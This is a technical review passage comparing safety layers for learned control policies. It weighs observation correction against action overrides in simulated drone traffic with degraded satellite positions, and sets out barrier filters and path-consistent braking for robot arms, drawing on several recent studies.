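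These trials measured task completion, not accidents, and none of the added objects affected the path that the arm had to take. But an object can be irrelevant to the instruction and still be in the way. If a layer paints over a glass that stands between the arm and the carrot, nothing in the policy's input would lead it to avoid the glass. A safety layer would need to treat everything the robot could hit as relevant.

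Liu and colleagues developed a more cautious kind of image correction as part of a system called BAS-VLA. It makes a filtered copy of the image that reduces colour casts, lighting effects and surface texture but keeps the shapes and layout. It then runs the unchanged policy on both images and blends the two actions:

executed action = (1 − w) π(o) + w π(C(o))

The weight w is always small. It shrinks towards zero late in the task, or when the two images look much the same, seem to differ in content, or lead to the same action. On one simulated task with an altered visual style, the success rate rose from 42% to 70% over 200 runs. In unaltered scenes it stayed at about 97%.

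The blended action is usually one that the policy did not propose for either image, so this method is partly an override. If one image leads the policy to pass a post on the left and the other leads it to pass on the right, the averaged action may steer into the post. The filter also depends on finding the right parts of the image. When Liu and colleagues deliberately damaged the outlines that mark the relevant objects, small errors lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points, but outlines that missed the target or were random lowered it by 18.5.

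### Correcting for a reader's bias

Reddy and colleagues' study of human operators explains how a layer can choose a false input that leads to a true belief. Their software keeps its own estimate of the state, as a probability b(s) for each possible state s. It also predicts the probabilities b_H(s | õ) that the person will hold after seeing an observation õ. It then shows the õ that minimises

D = Σ b(s) log( b(s) / b_H(s | õ) )

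This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a person is in one of four rooms and can hear about only one nearby object. The software knows the person is in room A. Every room has a plant, so a person who hears about the plant still gives room A a probability of 1/4, and D is log 4, about 1.4. The only piano is in room A, so mentioning it reduces D to zero. But if the person doesn't know where the piano is, hearing about it is no more useful than hearing about the plant.

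To learn how a person interprets what they see, the software asks them after each round what they were trying to do. It then calculates nearly ideal actions for that goal and looks for the beliefs that would best explain what the person actually did. Reddy and colleagues used this procedure in the navigation and landing tasks below. In the other two tasks, they assumed they already knew the limitation.

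| Task for the 12 participants | What the software showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time | The most informative rows | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with random rows (p < 0.01) |
| Drive a car in a video game whose picture kept freezing | A prediction of the current view | Higher driving score (p < 0.001) |
| Find a location on a grid from descriptions of nearby objects | Objects that were in one place only and on the person's map | Reached the goal sooner (p < 0.01) |
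| Keep a spacecraft level while landing | An exaggerated tilt indicator | Less tilt on average (p < 0.05) |

The p-values give the probability of a difference at least this large if the software had no effect. The gain with digits was small, although the software did much better than showing the rows from top to bottom. In the navigation and landing tasks, the fully assisted rounds always came last, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues think practice is unlikely to explain much of it, because performance improved sharply as soon as the assistance began.

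The researchers could not measure the participants' beliefs, so the study does not prove that people did better because their beliefs were more accurate. A simulation gives some support for that explanation. A simulated person with limited hearing found the way through a house in 73% of attempts without help and in all attempts with help. With help, the simulated person also had a more accurate belief about where they were.

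In another simulation, a trained driving policy replaced the human driver in the video game. The policy reacted to frozen pictures as if they were current, and it drove much better when the software showed it predictions instead. The software changed only the policy's inputs and did not override its decisions. The policy had one simple bias that the designers knew in advance, which is easier to correct than the unknown biases of a large network.

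### Unfamiliar images, ignored instructions and delay

Several recent experiments suggest that it is hard to know which parts of an image a large policy relies on. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) covered different parts of the camera image in simulated tasks. Covering the object the robot had to handle reduced the success rate of π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, by an average of 76 percentage points. For OpenVLA, covering the robot itself reduced success more (69 points) than covering the target object (48 points). Covering the background reduced the average success of every model they tested.

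These policies appear to use the background, perhaps to judge where things are, even though a designer might reasonably class it as irrelevant. The results could also have occurred because the covered images were unlike anything in the training data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either would be a problem for a correcting layer. BYOVLA's test would not settle the matter, because a large Δ shows that a region affects the policy's movements, not whether the effect is harmful.

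A safety layer could also edit the written instruction in a policy's input, for example by changing "pick up the bowl" to "stop". This would be much easier than editing an image, but current models often behave the same way after the instruction changes. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the instruction named a different object from the one in the original task. The unmodified policy carried out the old task in 712 of 800 runs and the new one in 18. Shi and colleagues found that replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" cut success from 75% to 30%, while other substitutions had little effect.

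*DERAIL* (2026) studies robots that receive new instructions in the middle of a task. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "remain still", policies often continued with recognisable parts of the task and sometimes completed it. A policy given extra training on that instruction still often failed to stop if the gripper was already close to an object. Replacing the camera image with a constant one, by contrast, reduced success to almost zero and produced erratic or repetitive movements.

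These policies therefore respond strongly to images and only weakly to words, so a layer that corrects the instruction may have no effect. Correcting the image can have a large effect, but a bad edit can make the robot move unpredictably. An override that cuts power to the motors would be a far more reliable way to stop the robot than blanking the image, which is not safe.

Editing an image also takes time. BYOVLA needed about two seconds to locate, test and edit the regions for Octo, plus up to three seconds for a single request to GPT-4o. Octo by itself can run 13 times a second, so it could make about 26 decisions in two seconds. Hancock and colleagues could accept the delay because nothing in their scenes moved except the robot and whatever it was handling. They ran the sensitivity test once, at the start, and found no benefit from repeating it at every step. They expect scenes with moving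 people or objects to require the full procedure at every step. BAS-VLA's image correction is faster, but a typical decision with it still takes 0.92 seconds.

A car travelling at 12 m/s covers 24 m in two seconds and 11 m in 0.92 seconds, so the corrected image would show a gap that no longer existed. A layer could try to compensate by predicting the present from old images, but when Reddy and colleagues lengthened the freezes in the driving game, up to about one second, the predictions became less accurate and the policy drove worse. Subtracting 20 m from a distance reading takes almost no time, which is a practical reason to correct a few measured quantities instead of a whole image when the policy accepts them as input.

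## A direct comparison on small drones with unreliable satellite positions

A delivery drone that follows a fixed route and controls only its speed needs a few numbers about nearby traffic, not an image. A safety layer can therefore correct its input almost instantly. Zongo and Wei compared observation correction with an action override in this setting. They used the same trained policy, position errors and danger estimate for both methods.

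### The traffic and the position errors

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) simulates about 65 drones per episode, flying along routes that cross and merge. The airspace comes from earlier work by the same group. Each route is about 10 km long, and drones enter it at least 30 seconds apart, which is 600 m at the cruising speed of 20 m/s.

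The drones can fly at 7.5 to 36 m/s. Each drone's policy chooses once a second whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and each change is about 2.57 m/s. The drones do not leave their routes or change height to avoid each other. Two drones are in conflict when they are less than 100 m apart horizontally, so a conflict is not necessarily a crash.

Every drone runs a copy of the same neural network, which was trained with accurate positions. The group's training method penalises a drone slightly for each neighbour within 500 m, more as the gap closes, and far more below 100 m. A fair test of observation correction requires a policy that performs well when its observations are accurate. This one averaged 0.02 conflicts per episode with accurate positions and no safety layer.

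Satellite positions are often wrong in cities because signals reflect off buildings. Zongo and colleagues cite errors of 10 to 60 m. Each drone broadcasts a position from its own receiver, so a drone's estimate of the surrounding traffic includes its own error and those of all its neighbours. An error of 60 m is most of the distance between drones that may fly 100 m apart, but it hardly matters for crewed aircraft, which Rahman (2025) notes keep about 5 nautical miles apart.

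Zongo and Wei model the observation as a blend of the truth and a falsehood:

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

Here s is the true state and ξ is a false state chosen by a simulated attacker. The false state can differ from the true one by up to 60 m on each horizontal axis and 2 m/s in speed. Subtracting s from both sides gives o − s = R(ξ − s), so the position error on each axis is at most 60R metres. If R is 0.5, every position reading can be wrong by up to 30 m on each axis. Headings stay exact. The attacker always makes drones seem further apart and slower to converge than they are, which hides danger.

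### One estimate, two uses

Neither safety layer knows R. The designer chooses an assumed value, R_max, and the layer looks for the most dangerous state that an error of that size would allow. Let r̃ be the observed position of one drone minus that of another. The estimate is

r* = r̃ − 2δ sign(r̃), with δ = 60 R_max

The sign function returns +1 or −1 for each axis separately. The formula moves each drone a distance δ towards the other on each axis. When R_max is 0.7, this shrinks the gap on each axis by 84 m. The layer also changes each drone's speed by 2R_max, or 1.4 m/s, in whichever direction makes the two converge faster.

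With the override, the policy first chooses an action based on the *uncorrected* observation. The override then predicts, from the worst-case state, where both drones will be one second after each of the three possible actions, assuming the other drone keeps its speed. It executes the action closest to the policy's choice among those that meet the barrier condition.

Observation correction puts the worst-case positions and speeds into the policy's input and executes the action the policy chooses. Both observation correction and overriding the policy's output take a negligible part of the one-second decision period.

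### What the barrier formula requires

The override measures safety with

h = (‖r‖² − D²) + α r·v

where r is the position of one drone relative to the other, v is its relative velocity, D is 100 m, and α is a number of seconds that the designer chooses. The bracket is positive when the drones are more than 100 m apart. The product r·v is negative when they are converging.

Writing the bracket as q makes the role of α clearer. The rate of change of ‖r‖² is 2 r·v, so q̇ = 2 r·v and

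h = q + (α/2) q̇

Then h ≥ 0 exactly when q̇ ≥ −(2/α) q, so the margin q may shrink at a rate of at most 2/α of its current size per second. That limit is 200% per second for α = 1 s, 40% for 5 s and 10% for 20 s, so a larger α makes the override act earlier. The override applies the usual barrier condition to h, with γ = 0.2.

### One pair of drones

Suppose a drone observes a second drone 200 m ahead on the same straight route. The follower is flying at 22 m/s and the leader at 18 m/s. R_max is 0.7 and α is 5 s.

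The worst-case gap is 200 − 84 = 116 m. The worst-case speeds are 23.4 and 16.6 m/s, so the drones are closing at 6.8 m/s, and

h = 116² − 100² − 5 × 116 × 6.8 = 13,456 − 10,000 − 3,944 = −488

The gap is over 100 m, but h is already negative because the drones are converging too fast for such a small margin. The next value of h must be at least 0.8 × (−488), or about −390.

| Follower's action | Closing speed | Gap after 1 s | New h | Allowed? |
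|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4.23 m/s | 111.8 m | 129 | Yes |
| Hold speed | 6.80 m/s | 109.2 m | −1,788 | No |
| Speed up | 9.37 m/s | 106.6 m | −3,626 | No |

The override slows the follower down, whatever its policy proposed. (The proof that a machine never leaves its safe set does not cover this case, because h started below zero. The condition only makes the shortfall shrink by at least a fifth each second.)

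Observation correction would instead give the policy a gap of 116 m and a closing speed of 6.8 m/s. A policy penalized for short gaps would probably slow down too, so both methods may well have the same effect at this moment, but they can differ in the following seconds. If the sensor readings are accurate, the override makes the follower slow down once more and then lets it hold its speed. The policy can then act on its uncorrected reading of about 200 m again, and it may speed up as soon as the barrier condition allows. With observation correction, the policy uses the shorter gap for every decision.

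The override steps in at a larger gap when α is larger. If the worst-case closing speed is 6.8 m/s, the override stops allowing the follower to hold its speed once the observed gap shrinks to 226 m for α = 1 s, 241 m for 5 s, 262 m for 10 s and 311 m for 20 s.

### What happened in the simulations

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes for each setting, raising R from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Correcting the observations cut the average number of conflicts per episode from 0.24 to 0.02, which they report as a 90% reduction, and raised the average minimum separation from 250 m to 375 m. With the override, both measures were statistically indistinguishable from those of the policy alone at every value of R_max.

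The table gives their results for observation correction with R_max at 0.7 and α at 5 s. The values in the last column are calculated from the error model, not measured, for the case where two drones are in line with each other and the attacker uses its full allowance.

| R | Conflicts per episode, policy alone | Conflicts per episode, corrected observations | Gap in the policy's corrected input |
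|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 84 m too short |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 54 m too short |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 42 m too short |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 24 m too short |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 6 m too long |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 36 m too long |
| Average of all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

In every setting, at least one action met the barrier condition in nearly every decision, so a lack of permitted actions does not explain the override's failure. With R_max at 0.7 or below, the override changed a fairly small share of the policy's decisions. With R_max at 1 and small real errors, it changed nearly all of them, but the drones were no safer.

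Observation correction depended heavily on R_max. With R_max = 0.1, it removed too little error, and its conflict rate was close to that of the policy alone from R = 0.25 upwards. With R_max = 1, it caused more conflicts than the policy alone when positions were accurate. An R_max of about 0.7 worked well at most error levels. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7 to 1 for streets between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs.

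Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a simulated vehicle avoiding a pedestrian. Like Sun and Zheng's, their method chooses the action whose worst-case outcome is best, instead of giving the policy one worst position. It worked best when the assumed error was close to the size of the actual attack. When the assumed error was far too large, the vehicle moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. They think this extreme caution took it into situations unlike those in its training.

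The two layers also responded differently to α. The override had a moderate conflict rate at α = 1 s, nearly matched the policy alone at 10 s, and did worse than the policy alone at 20 s. Observation correction gave similar results at all four values. α does not appear in Zongo and Wei's formulas for the corrected positions and speeds, so changing it cannot alter what the policy receives. The sweep shows that the override is sensitive to its settings. It does not test how robust correction is, although Zongo and Wei count the similar results as a strength of correction.

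### More conflicts when positions were accurate

When positions were accurate, the conflict rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode with observation correction, or from 2 conflicts to 8 over 100 episodes. If the correction made no difference, each of the 10 conflicts would be equally likely to occur with or without it, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would be about 11%.

That is weak evidence of harm, and it is weaker if one bad episode produced several of the eight conflicts, because the calculation treats them as independent. The calculation is also approximate, since some of the published percentages do not fit whole numbers of conflicts in 100 episodes. For example, a fall from 0.23 to 0.01 is 96%, but the paper gives 98%.

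Harm is still plausible. The correction made gaps look up to 84 m too short on each axis, and the conflict rate also rose when R_max was 1. Four times as many episodes at the same rates would give 8 conflicts against 32, which would very rarely happen by chance. The benefit at higher error levels is much clearer. At R = 0.5, conflicts fell from 31 to 1, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in ten million times.

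The possible harm matters because satellite errors vary from street to street. A drone with a fixed R_max of 0.7 would keep applying the same large correction after leaving a city centre for open country, where its positions may be accurate. A layer that estimated the current error would avoid this, but Zongo and Wei did not test one.

### Did the override fail because it overrode?

Zongo and Wei blame the override's one-second horizon, which they say disrupted the longer sequences of speed changes the policy had learned. They point out that the override did worse as α rose and it intervened in more encounters the policy would have resolved by itself.

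The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the two arms differ in more than decision authority. The policy under the override chose its actions from the corrupted observation, and at moderate values of R_max the override let most of those actions through. The other policy had better information at every step, which could account for most of the gap between the two results even if overriding did no harm.

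Zongo and Wei did not test correction and overriding together, which would help separate the explanations. In the notation used earlier, this arm would execute F(s*, π(o*)), so the policy would receive the corrected observation and the override would check its chosen action. If this arm had as few conflicts as correction alone, the original override's problems came mostly from the policy's bad information. If conflicts rose again, overriding would itself be harmful.

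The attack also suited the correction unusually well. The attacker always lengthens gaps and the correction always shortens them, so the two largely cancel. When R is 0.7, the attack makes the gap along an axis 84 m too long and the correction subtracts 84 m, so the "worst-case" input is the true gap. The conflict rates fit this account only loosely. They were lowest in the middle of the table and higher at both ends, as expected, but an uncorrected error of 30 m at R = 0.25 led to 0.19 conflicts per episode, while a remaining error of 36 m at R = 1 led to only 0.08.

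The study therefore mainly shows that a competent policy does well when a layer restores roughly accurate information. It is weaker evidence that the policy copes with inputs that are much too pessimistic. A signal reflected off a building can also make a gap look shorter than it is. If it did so by 84 m, the correction would remove another 84 m, and a true gap of 300 m would reach the policy as 132 m. Zongo and Wei regard their attack as the severest case and as covering milder ones. That is reasonable for an unprotected policy, but not for one whose safety layer is built to reverse exactly that attack.

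An earlier module from the same group makes no assumption about the direction of the error. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) added random noise to five copies of the observation, ran the policy on each copy and took a majority vote. This suits errors that scatter around the truth, but it would do little against an attacker who pushes every reading the same way, because all five copies would share the bias.

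The override was also a weak example of its kind. Its best results came at α = 1 s, but the main table for correction uses 5 s, and Zongo and Wei kept γ at 0.2 throughout. At α = 20 s, the barrier formula can give a higher value of h, meaning safer, when two drones are closer together. For two drones 116 m apart and closing at 20 m/s, h is about −42,900. If both hold their speed for a second, the gap falls to 96 m and h rises to about −39,200, because the product of gap and closing speed has become smaller. This may partly explain why the override did worse than no safety layer at that setting.

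The override has a further weakness where routes cross. Suppose two drones approach a crossing at right angles and at the same speed, one 50 m nearer to it than the other. If neither changes speed, they will be about 35 m (50/√2) apart at their closest. If only the further one slows down, that distance grows. But each override treats the other drone's speed as constant, so both may slow down together, and if they slow by the same amount, they still pass 35 m apart. A trained policy can learn which drone should give way. This supports Zongo and Wei's claim that the policy's learned behaviour was worth keeping, although a better override could include a priority rule.

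Zongo and Wei do not conclude that overrides are inherently ineffective. They note that others have had good results by training the filter and the policy together.

### Delay and extra manoeuvres

A drone can avoid many conflicts by flying slowly. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that corrected observations make drones slow down earlier and more often, which can lengthen flights and reduce the number of drones the airspace can handle. They measured neither effect, but the average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m, when the standard is only 100 m, which suggests that the effects could be substantial.

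Research on larger unmanned aircraft offers some guidance. NASA's DAIDALUS software warns a remote pilot about nearby traffic and displays the headings that would avoid a conflict. To allow for sensor errors, it adds "phantom" aircraft around the measured position of each real one and combines the warnings for all of them. *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Abramson, Refai and colleagues, 2020) tested this on more than 80,000 simulated encounters with a model of how pilots respond.

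When radar errors were present and no allowance was made for them, losses of separation were 16.2% as severe as they would have been if the pilot had done nothing. The most cautious phantom settings reduced this to about 6.5%, but the simulated pilots then had to make more than twice as many manoeuvres. With those settings, pilots were also told too early that no conflict-free heading was left. The best compromise allowed for errors of two standard deviations in horizontal position, and simple fixed buffers did nearly as well.

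Treating uncertain traffic as closer than it probably is can add to a human pilot's workload or delay a drone. Without a measure of delay, we can't tell how much of the improvement in Zongo and Wei's results came from better decisions and how much from slower traffic. Testing the same policy with uncorrected observations and a lower speed limit would be a useful comparison.

### Where the worst-case formula goes wrong

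The published formula subtracts 84 m from the gap on each axis, even when the gap is smaller than that. If two drones are 50 m apart on one axis, the smallest gap that the errors allow is zero, but the formula gives −34 m, which puts the other drone on the opposite side.

Drones on the same route can easily be less than 84 m apart on one axis. In the worked example, suppose the observed leader is also 2 m to the left of the follower's path. The formula puts it 116 m ahead and 82 m to the right, which is 142 m away in a straight line, but it could really be as close as 116 m. The 2 m sideways offset changes h from −488 to about +6,200.

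At very short range the formula can hide a conflict completely. Two drones that appear to be 5 m apart on both axes become 79 m apart on both, a distance of 112 m, which is more than the required separation. A safer version would stop at zero on each axis:

r* = sign(r̃) × max(|r̃| − 2δ, 0)

It is unclear whether the simulation used the formula exactly as printed. If it did, both layers often worked from an estimate that was not the worst case, which makes the good results for correction more surprising. DAIDALUS is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake because it keeps the measured aircraft alongside the phantoms, so a badly placed phantom cannot hide a real aircraft. It also makes a smaller allowance for velocity errors at long range because, as Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle explain in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, a slight velocity error leads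 to a very wide range of predicted positions when aircraft are far apart.

The formula also causes a problem when a drone has neighbours on both sides, because it covers one pair at a time. Suppose drone B is observed 200 m behind drone A and 200 m ahead of drone C. The worst case for A and B moves B 42 m forward, and the worst case for B and C moves it 42 m back. An input that combines the two places both neighbours 116 m from B, so A and C would be only 232 m apart. No true state could produce that input, because A and C are observed 400 m apart and errors of this size could not bring them closer than 316 m. Zongo and Wei do not explain how they merged the pairs.

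The same three drones pose a harder problem for the override. If A flies at 18 m/s, B at 20 m/s and C at 22 m/s, B must slow down to satisfy the barrier condition with A and speed up to satisfy it with C, so no action satisfies both. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem, in which a state can be safe for every pair of vehicles taken separately and still leave no action that is safe for all of them. Control engineers call a region of such states a "leaky corner". Collision-avoidance systems for airliners rely on air traffic planning to keep encounters to two aircraft.

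In Zongo and Wei's simulations, the override almost always had a permitted action, so either such groups of three were rare or the override did not check every neighbour at once. Drones entered a route 600 m apart, which would help to keep such groups rare except near crossings and merging points. Denser traffic would be a harder test for both layers, since observation correction also depends on the policy responding reasonably to an impossible observation.

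### Drones with different false pictures

Observation correction also gives each drone its own version of the traffic positions. Two drones that receive the same broadcasts get the same shortened gap. But in a group of three drones, A, B and C, B appears closer to A in A's input and closer to C in C's input. During training, all the drones had accurate positions, so any coordination they learned relied on their inputs agreeing about where each drone was.

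Conroy, Bareiss and colleagues (2014), in *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing*, flew two small quadcopters that tracked each other by camera and did not communicate. Each was programmed to make half of the change needed to avoid a collision. When they met head-on, small measurement errors sometimes caused their position estimates to disagree, so both steered to the same side, then both switched. They never collided, even when their operators tried to make them.

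*Reciprocal Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance with Asymmetric State Uncertainty* (Shah, Angeris and Schwager, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, robots can avoid collisions even when their estimates of each other's positions are inconsistent. Each robot keeps a set of all the places where each other robot might be at the next step. It moves only to a position outside all of these sets, and if there is none, it stays where it is. The proof only requires each set to contain that robot's actual next position, so the robots' sets don't have to agree. If robot 1 moves, its new position is outside its set for robot 2, while robot 2's new position is inside that set, so the two positions differ. If neither robot moves, they remain as far apart as before.

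The simulated drones do not meet these conditions. They cannot fly slower than 7.5 m/s, so they cannot stay in place, although Shah and colleagues extend the proof to robots that need some distance to stop. More importantly, observation correction reports one dangerous position and relies on the policy to react well, so a drone can still enter any part of the uncertain region.

Training cannot always remove the problem either. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, studied teams in which an attacker can show every agent a different false state. They proved that a joint policy that is best in every true state does not always exist, because a choice that helps in one state can hurt in another that looks the same to the agents. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is a policy with the best worst-case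 result on average over the starting states. A designer therefore has to decide which situations matter most.

Conflicts fell sharply in Zongo and Wei's airspace even though the drones had inconsistent pictures of the traffic. That is reassuring for traffic of this density when drones can only change their speed. Drones that can also turn might get into the back-and-forth that Conroy and colleagues observed.

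### Training the policy to expect bad positions

The main alternative to a runtime layer is to train the policy on corrupted positions in the first place. Zongo and colleagues had done this for the same airspace in March 2026, four months before the comparison of the two layers. They first trained an ordinary policy on accurate data, together with a network V that estimates future reward. They then continued the training and, with probability R, replaced each observation S with a false one:

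Ξ = S − κ × sign(∇V(S))

The gradient ∇V gives the direction in which the estimated reward rises fastest. The formula changes every number in the observation by its maximum error κ in the direction that lowers V. If the policy's reward depends mainly on keeping its distance from traffic, this will often make the traffic look more dangerous than it is.

The training also rewarded the policy for responding to the false observation much as it would to the true one, and for staying close to the original policy when the data were accurate. Without the first reward, performance dropped sharply once more than about half of the observations were false, and without the second, the drones had many conflicts even when the position data were accurate.

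Over 100 episodes at each level, the robust policy kept conflicts near zero until about 35% of observations were false, compared with about 25% for the ordinary policy. At 95%, the robust policy had about 5 conflicts per episode and the ordinary one about 18. The two did about equally well with accurate positions, so this training did not visibly reduce safety in that case, whereas observation correction may have.

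These levels are not directly comparable with those in the July study, because R means something different there. In March, an R of 0.35 meant that about a third of observations had errors of up to 60 m and the rest were exact. In July, it meant that every observation had errors of up to 21 m. The conflict counts are also on very different scales, since the ordinary policy never exceeded 0.67 conflicts per episode at the levels Zongo and Wei tabulated in July. The March attack also changed headings by up to 5°, which may explain some of the difference.

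The direction of the error may also matter, and if so, the March results suggest a risk for observation correction. An ordinary policy did very badly on false observations that probably exaggerated the danger, and a layer with too high an R_max also exaggerates danger. In the July tests with accurate positions, however, correction led to only 0.08 conflicts per episode, which suggests that the policy can tolerate a steady exaggeration of 84 m. Neither study tested its exaggeration under the other's conditions.

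In the March study, an observation's chance of being false did not depend on whether the previous one was false. A real attacker can take over a receiver and then slowly shift the reported position, so that every reading looks plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect their training to help less against such persistent attacks. Observation correction uses only the current reading and the assumed error, so a slow drift should not weaken it until the error exceeds R_max. Zongo and Wei expect training and correction to work well together, but they tested correction only on the ordinary policy.

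## How overriding can make a trained policy fail

The drone study does not show whether its override failed because it checked only one step ahead. Research on robot arms, cars and teams of robots shows more clearly how a correction that looks safe can cause problems later. The correction can interrupt a manoeuvre halfway, move the machine to a state that the policy's training never covered, or cancel the policy's command so exactly that the machine stops for good.

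### Interrupting a manoeuvre halfway

Suppose a car is waiting to cross a road. A lorry is 60 m away and approaching at 10 m/s, so it will arrive in six seconds. The car needs four seconds to cross, and its policy starts the crossing. Once a second, a simple safety layer predicts how far away the lorry will be a second later, and stops the car if the distance is less than 45 m. The car passes the first check, because the lorry will still be 50 m away, and moves into the road. It fails the second, because the lorry will be 40 m away. The safety layer therefore stops the car in the lorry's path, although the car would otherwise have cleared the road two seconds before the lorry arrived.

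This rule is not a valid control barrier function, because it lets the car reach a place where obeying the rule is dangerous. A layer that checked the whole crossing would have kept the car at the kerb or let it finish. Even a valid barrier tests only the next step, so it can reject a move that briefly reduces the safety margin but increases it afterwards. The car stays safe but may take much longer to cross.

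Tuning does not remove the problem. Raising γ makes a filter less restrictive but also more short-sighted (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025, *When are safety filters safe?*).

Overrides can work much better when they look further ahead. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports tests of a filter that used an exact simulator to predict the results of a robot policy's actions. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. For the π0.5 model on one benchmark, the share rose from 65.7% to 91.4%, with 55 episodes becoming safe and one becoming unsafe. Its success rate changed by less than 3 points on each of three benchmarks. A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so these figures show what an override could achieve with nearly perfect foresight.

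A longer horizon is not always enough. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, describe a simulated car that had to turn left across oncoming traffic. The trained planner proposed a smooth turn that would have hit an oncoming car. One of the safety methods they tested enforced barrier conditions over several future steps. It avoided the collision with a plan that swerved into the oncoming lane, although waiting for a gap would have been enough. Nothing in the method favoured staying close to the planner's proposal.

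### Moving the machine into unfamiliar states

Many robot arms learn from recordings of people operating them. A *diffusion policy* generates similar movements the way diffusion models generate images, by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. The current observation guides this process, but because the starting noise is random, the same observation can lead to many different proposed movements, such as going around a cup on the left or on the right.

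Most diffusion policies generate an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions, in a single decision. This keeps successive movements consistent and lets the robot work faster. For example, a policy might generate 16 actions, of which the robot executes the first six before the policy receives a new observation and generates a new chunk.

Suppose every training recording shows a gripper coming down on a block from above, never more than 5 cm to either side. A person reaches across the table, and an override moves the gripper 20 cm to the left. The person is safe, but the policy must now generate its next chunk from an arm position and a camera view absent from the recordings. It might return to the block, or it might close the gripper in mid-air. Each wrong movement can take the arm further from the recorded positions.

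*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same process for vision-language-action models. If the demonstrations contain no examples of a filter's corrections, executing those corrections leads to states the policy has not seen, where its actions become unreliable and the task fails. Policies that learn by trial and error should be less affected, because they have usually practised recovering from their own mistakes.

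### Braking along the policy's own path

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), an override that avoids moving the arm to unfamiliar places. PACS can slow or stop the arm but never changes its path.

PACS adds up the joint movements in a chunk to get a series of waypoints. It then calculates the fastest smooth motion through all of them within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Up to 1,000 times a second, it takes the next short piece of this motion and attaches a stopping manoeuvre that stays on the same path. It works out every place the robot could occupy during this combined motion and every place a person could reach in the same time. If the two regions do not overlap, the robot carries out the next piece; otherwise, it follows the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

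The robot therefore always has a verified stop available, however badly the policy behaves. This guarantee holds only if the designers have correctly bounded how fast people can move, how wrong the sensors can be and how far the arm can stray from its planned motion.

For tasks that require contact, PACS lets the regions overlap if the robot's kinetic energy is below a threshold for pain or injury. The threshold was 0.265 joules for a hand that was free to move, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 joules for an eye.

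Braking could create an unfamiliar state. A person demonstrating a task seldom stops halfway to a block, so a policy that takes the arm's speed as an input might have no training examples of zero speed at that point. Römer and colleagues therefore gave the real robot's policy only camera images and joint angles. An arm stopped halfway then produces almost the same observation as one passing through, so the policy continues as it would have without the stop.

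Their simulated policy, by contrast, received positions from the last two time steps, which is enough to work out a speed. Braking did not reduce its success rate either, so the experiments do not show how much leaving speed out of the inputs matters.

### Barrier filter against braking

For the simulations, Römer and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 200 human demonstrations of each of three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. They then added a ball that moved around the tabletop. The table gives the share of 100 attempts that succeeded.

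| Method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no safety layer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS with braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Braking, one action at a time, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Braking, one action at a time, gentle contact allowed | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
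| PACS, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The fairest baseline for the safety layers is a success rate of 0.70, because that was the policy's rate when the arm was controlled through its joints, as it was with every safety layer. The original controller moved the gripper directly and reached 0.91. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop to small errors in converting between the two kinds of command. Compared with the 0.70 baseline, braking did not measurably reduce the success rate, while the barrier filter reduced it almost to zero.

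The versions that planned a separate motion for each action, instead of one smooth motion through the whole chunk, also kept to the policy's path but succeeded much less often than PACS. An override can therefore disrupt a policy even when it keeps to the policy's path, by changing how one action leads into the next.

Römer and colleagues then tested PACS on a real robot arm, with 30 trials for each combination of task and policy. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones. It succeeded in 13 of 30 trials with the barrier filter and 24 of 30 with PACS. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

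In one of the other two tasks, the arm took blocks from a moving hand. In the other, it brought food on a fork to a mouth, which in the measured trials was a hole cut in a printed picture of a face. Across all the real tasks, the unfiltered policies completed 79% of trials but never completed one without a safety violation. With PACS, they completed 80%, all of them safely.

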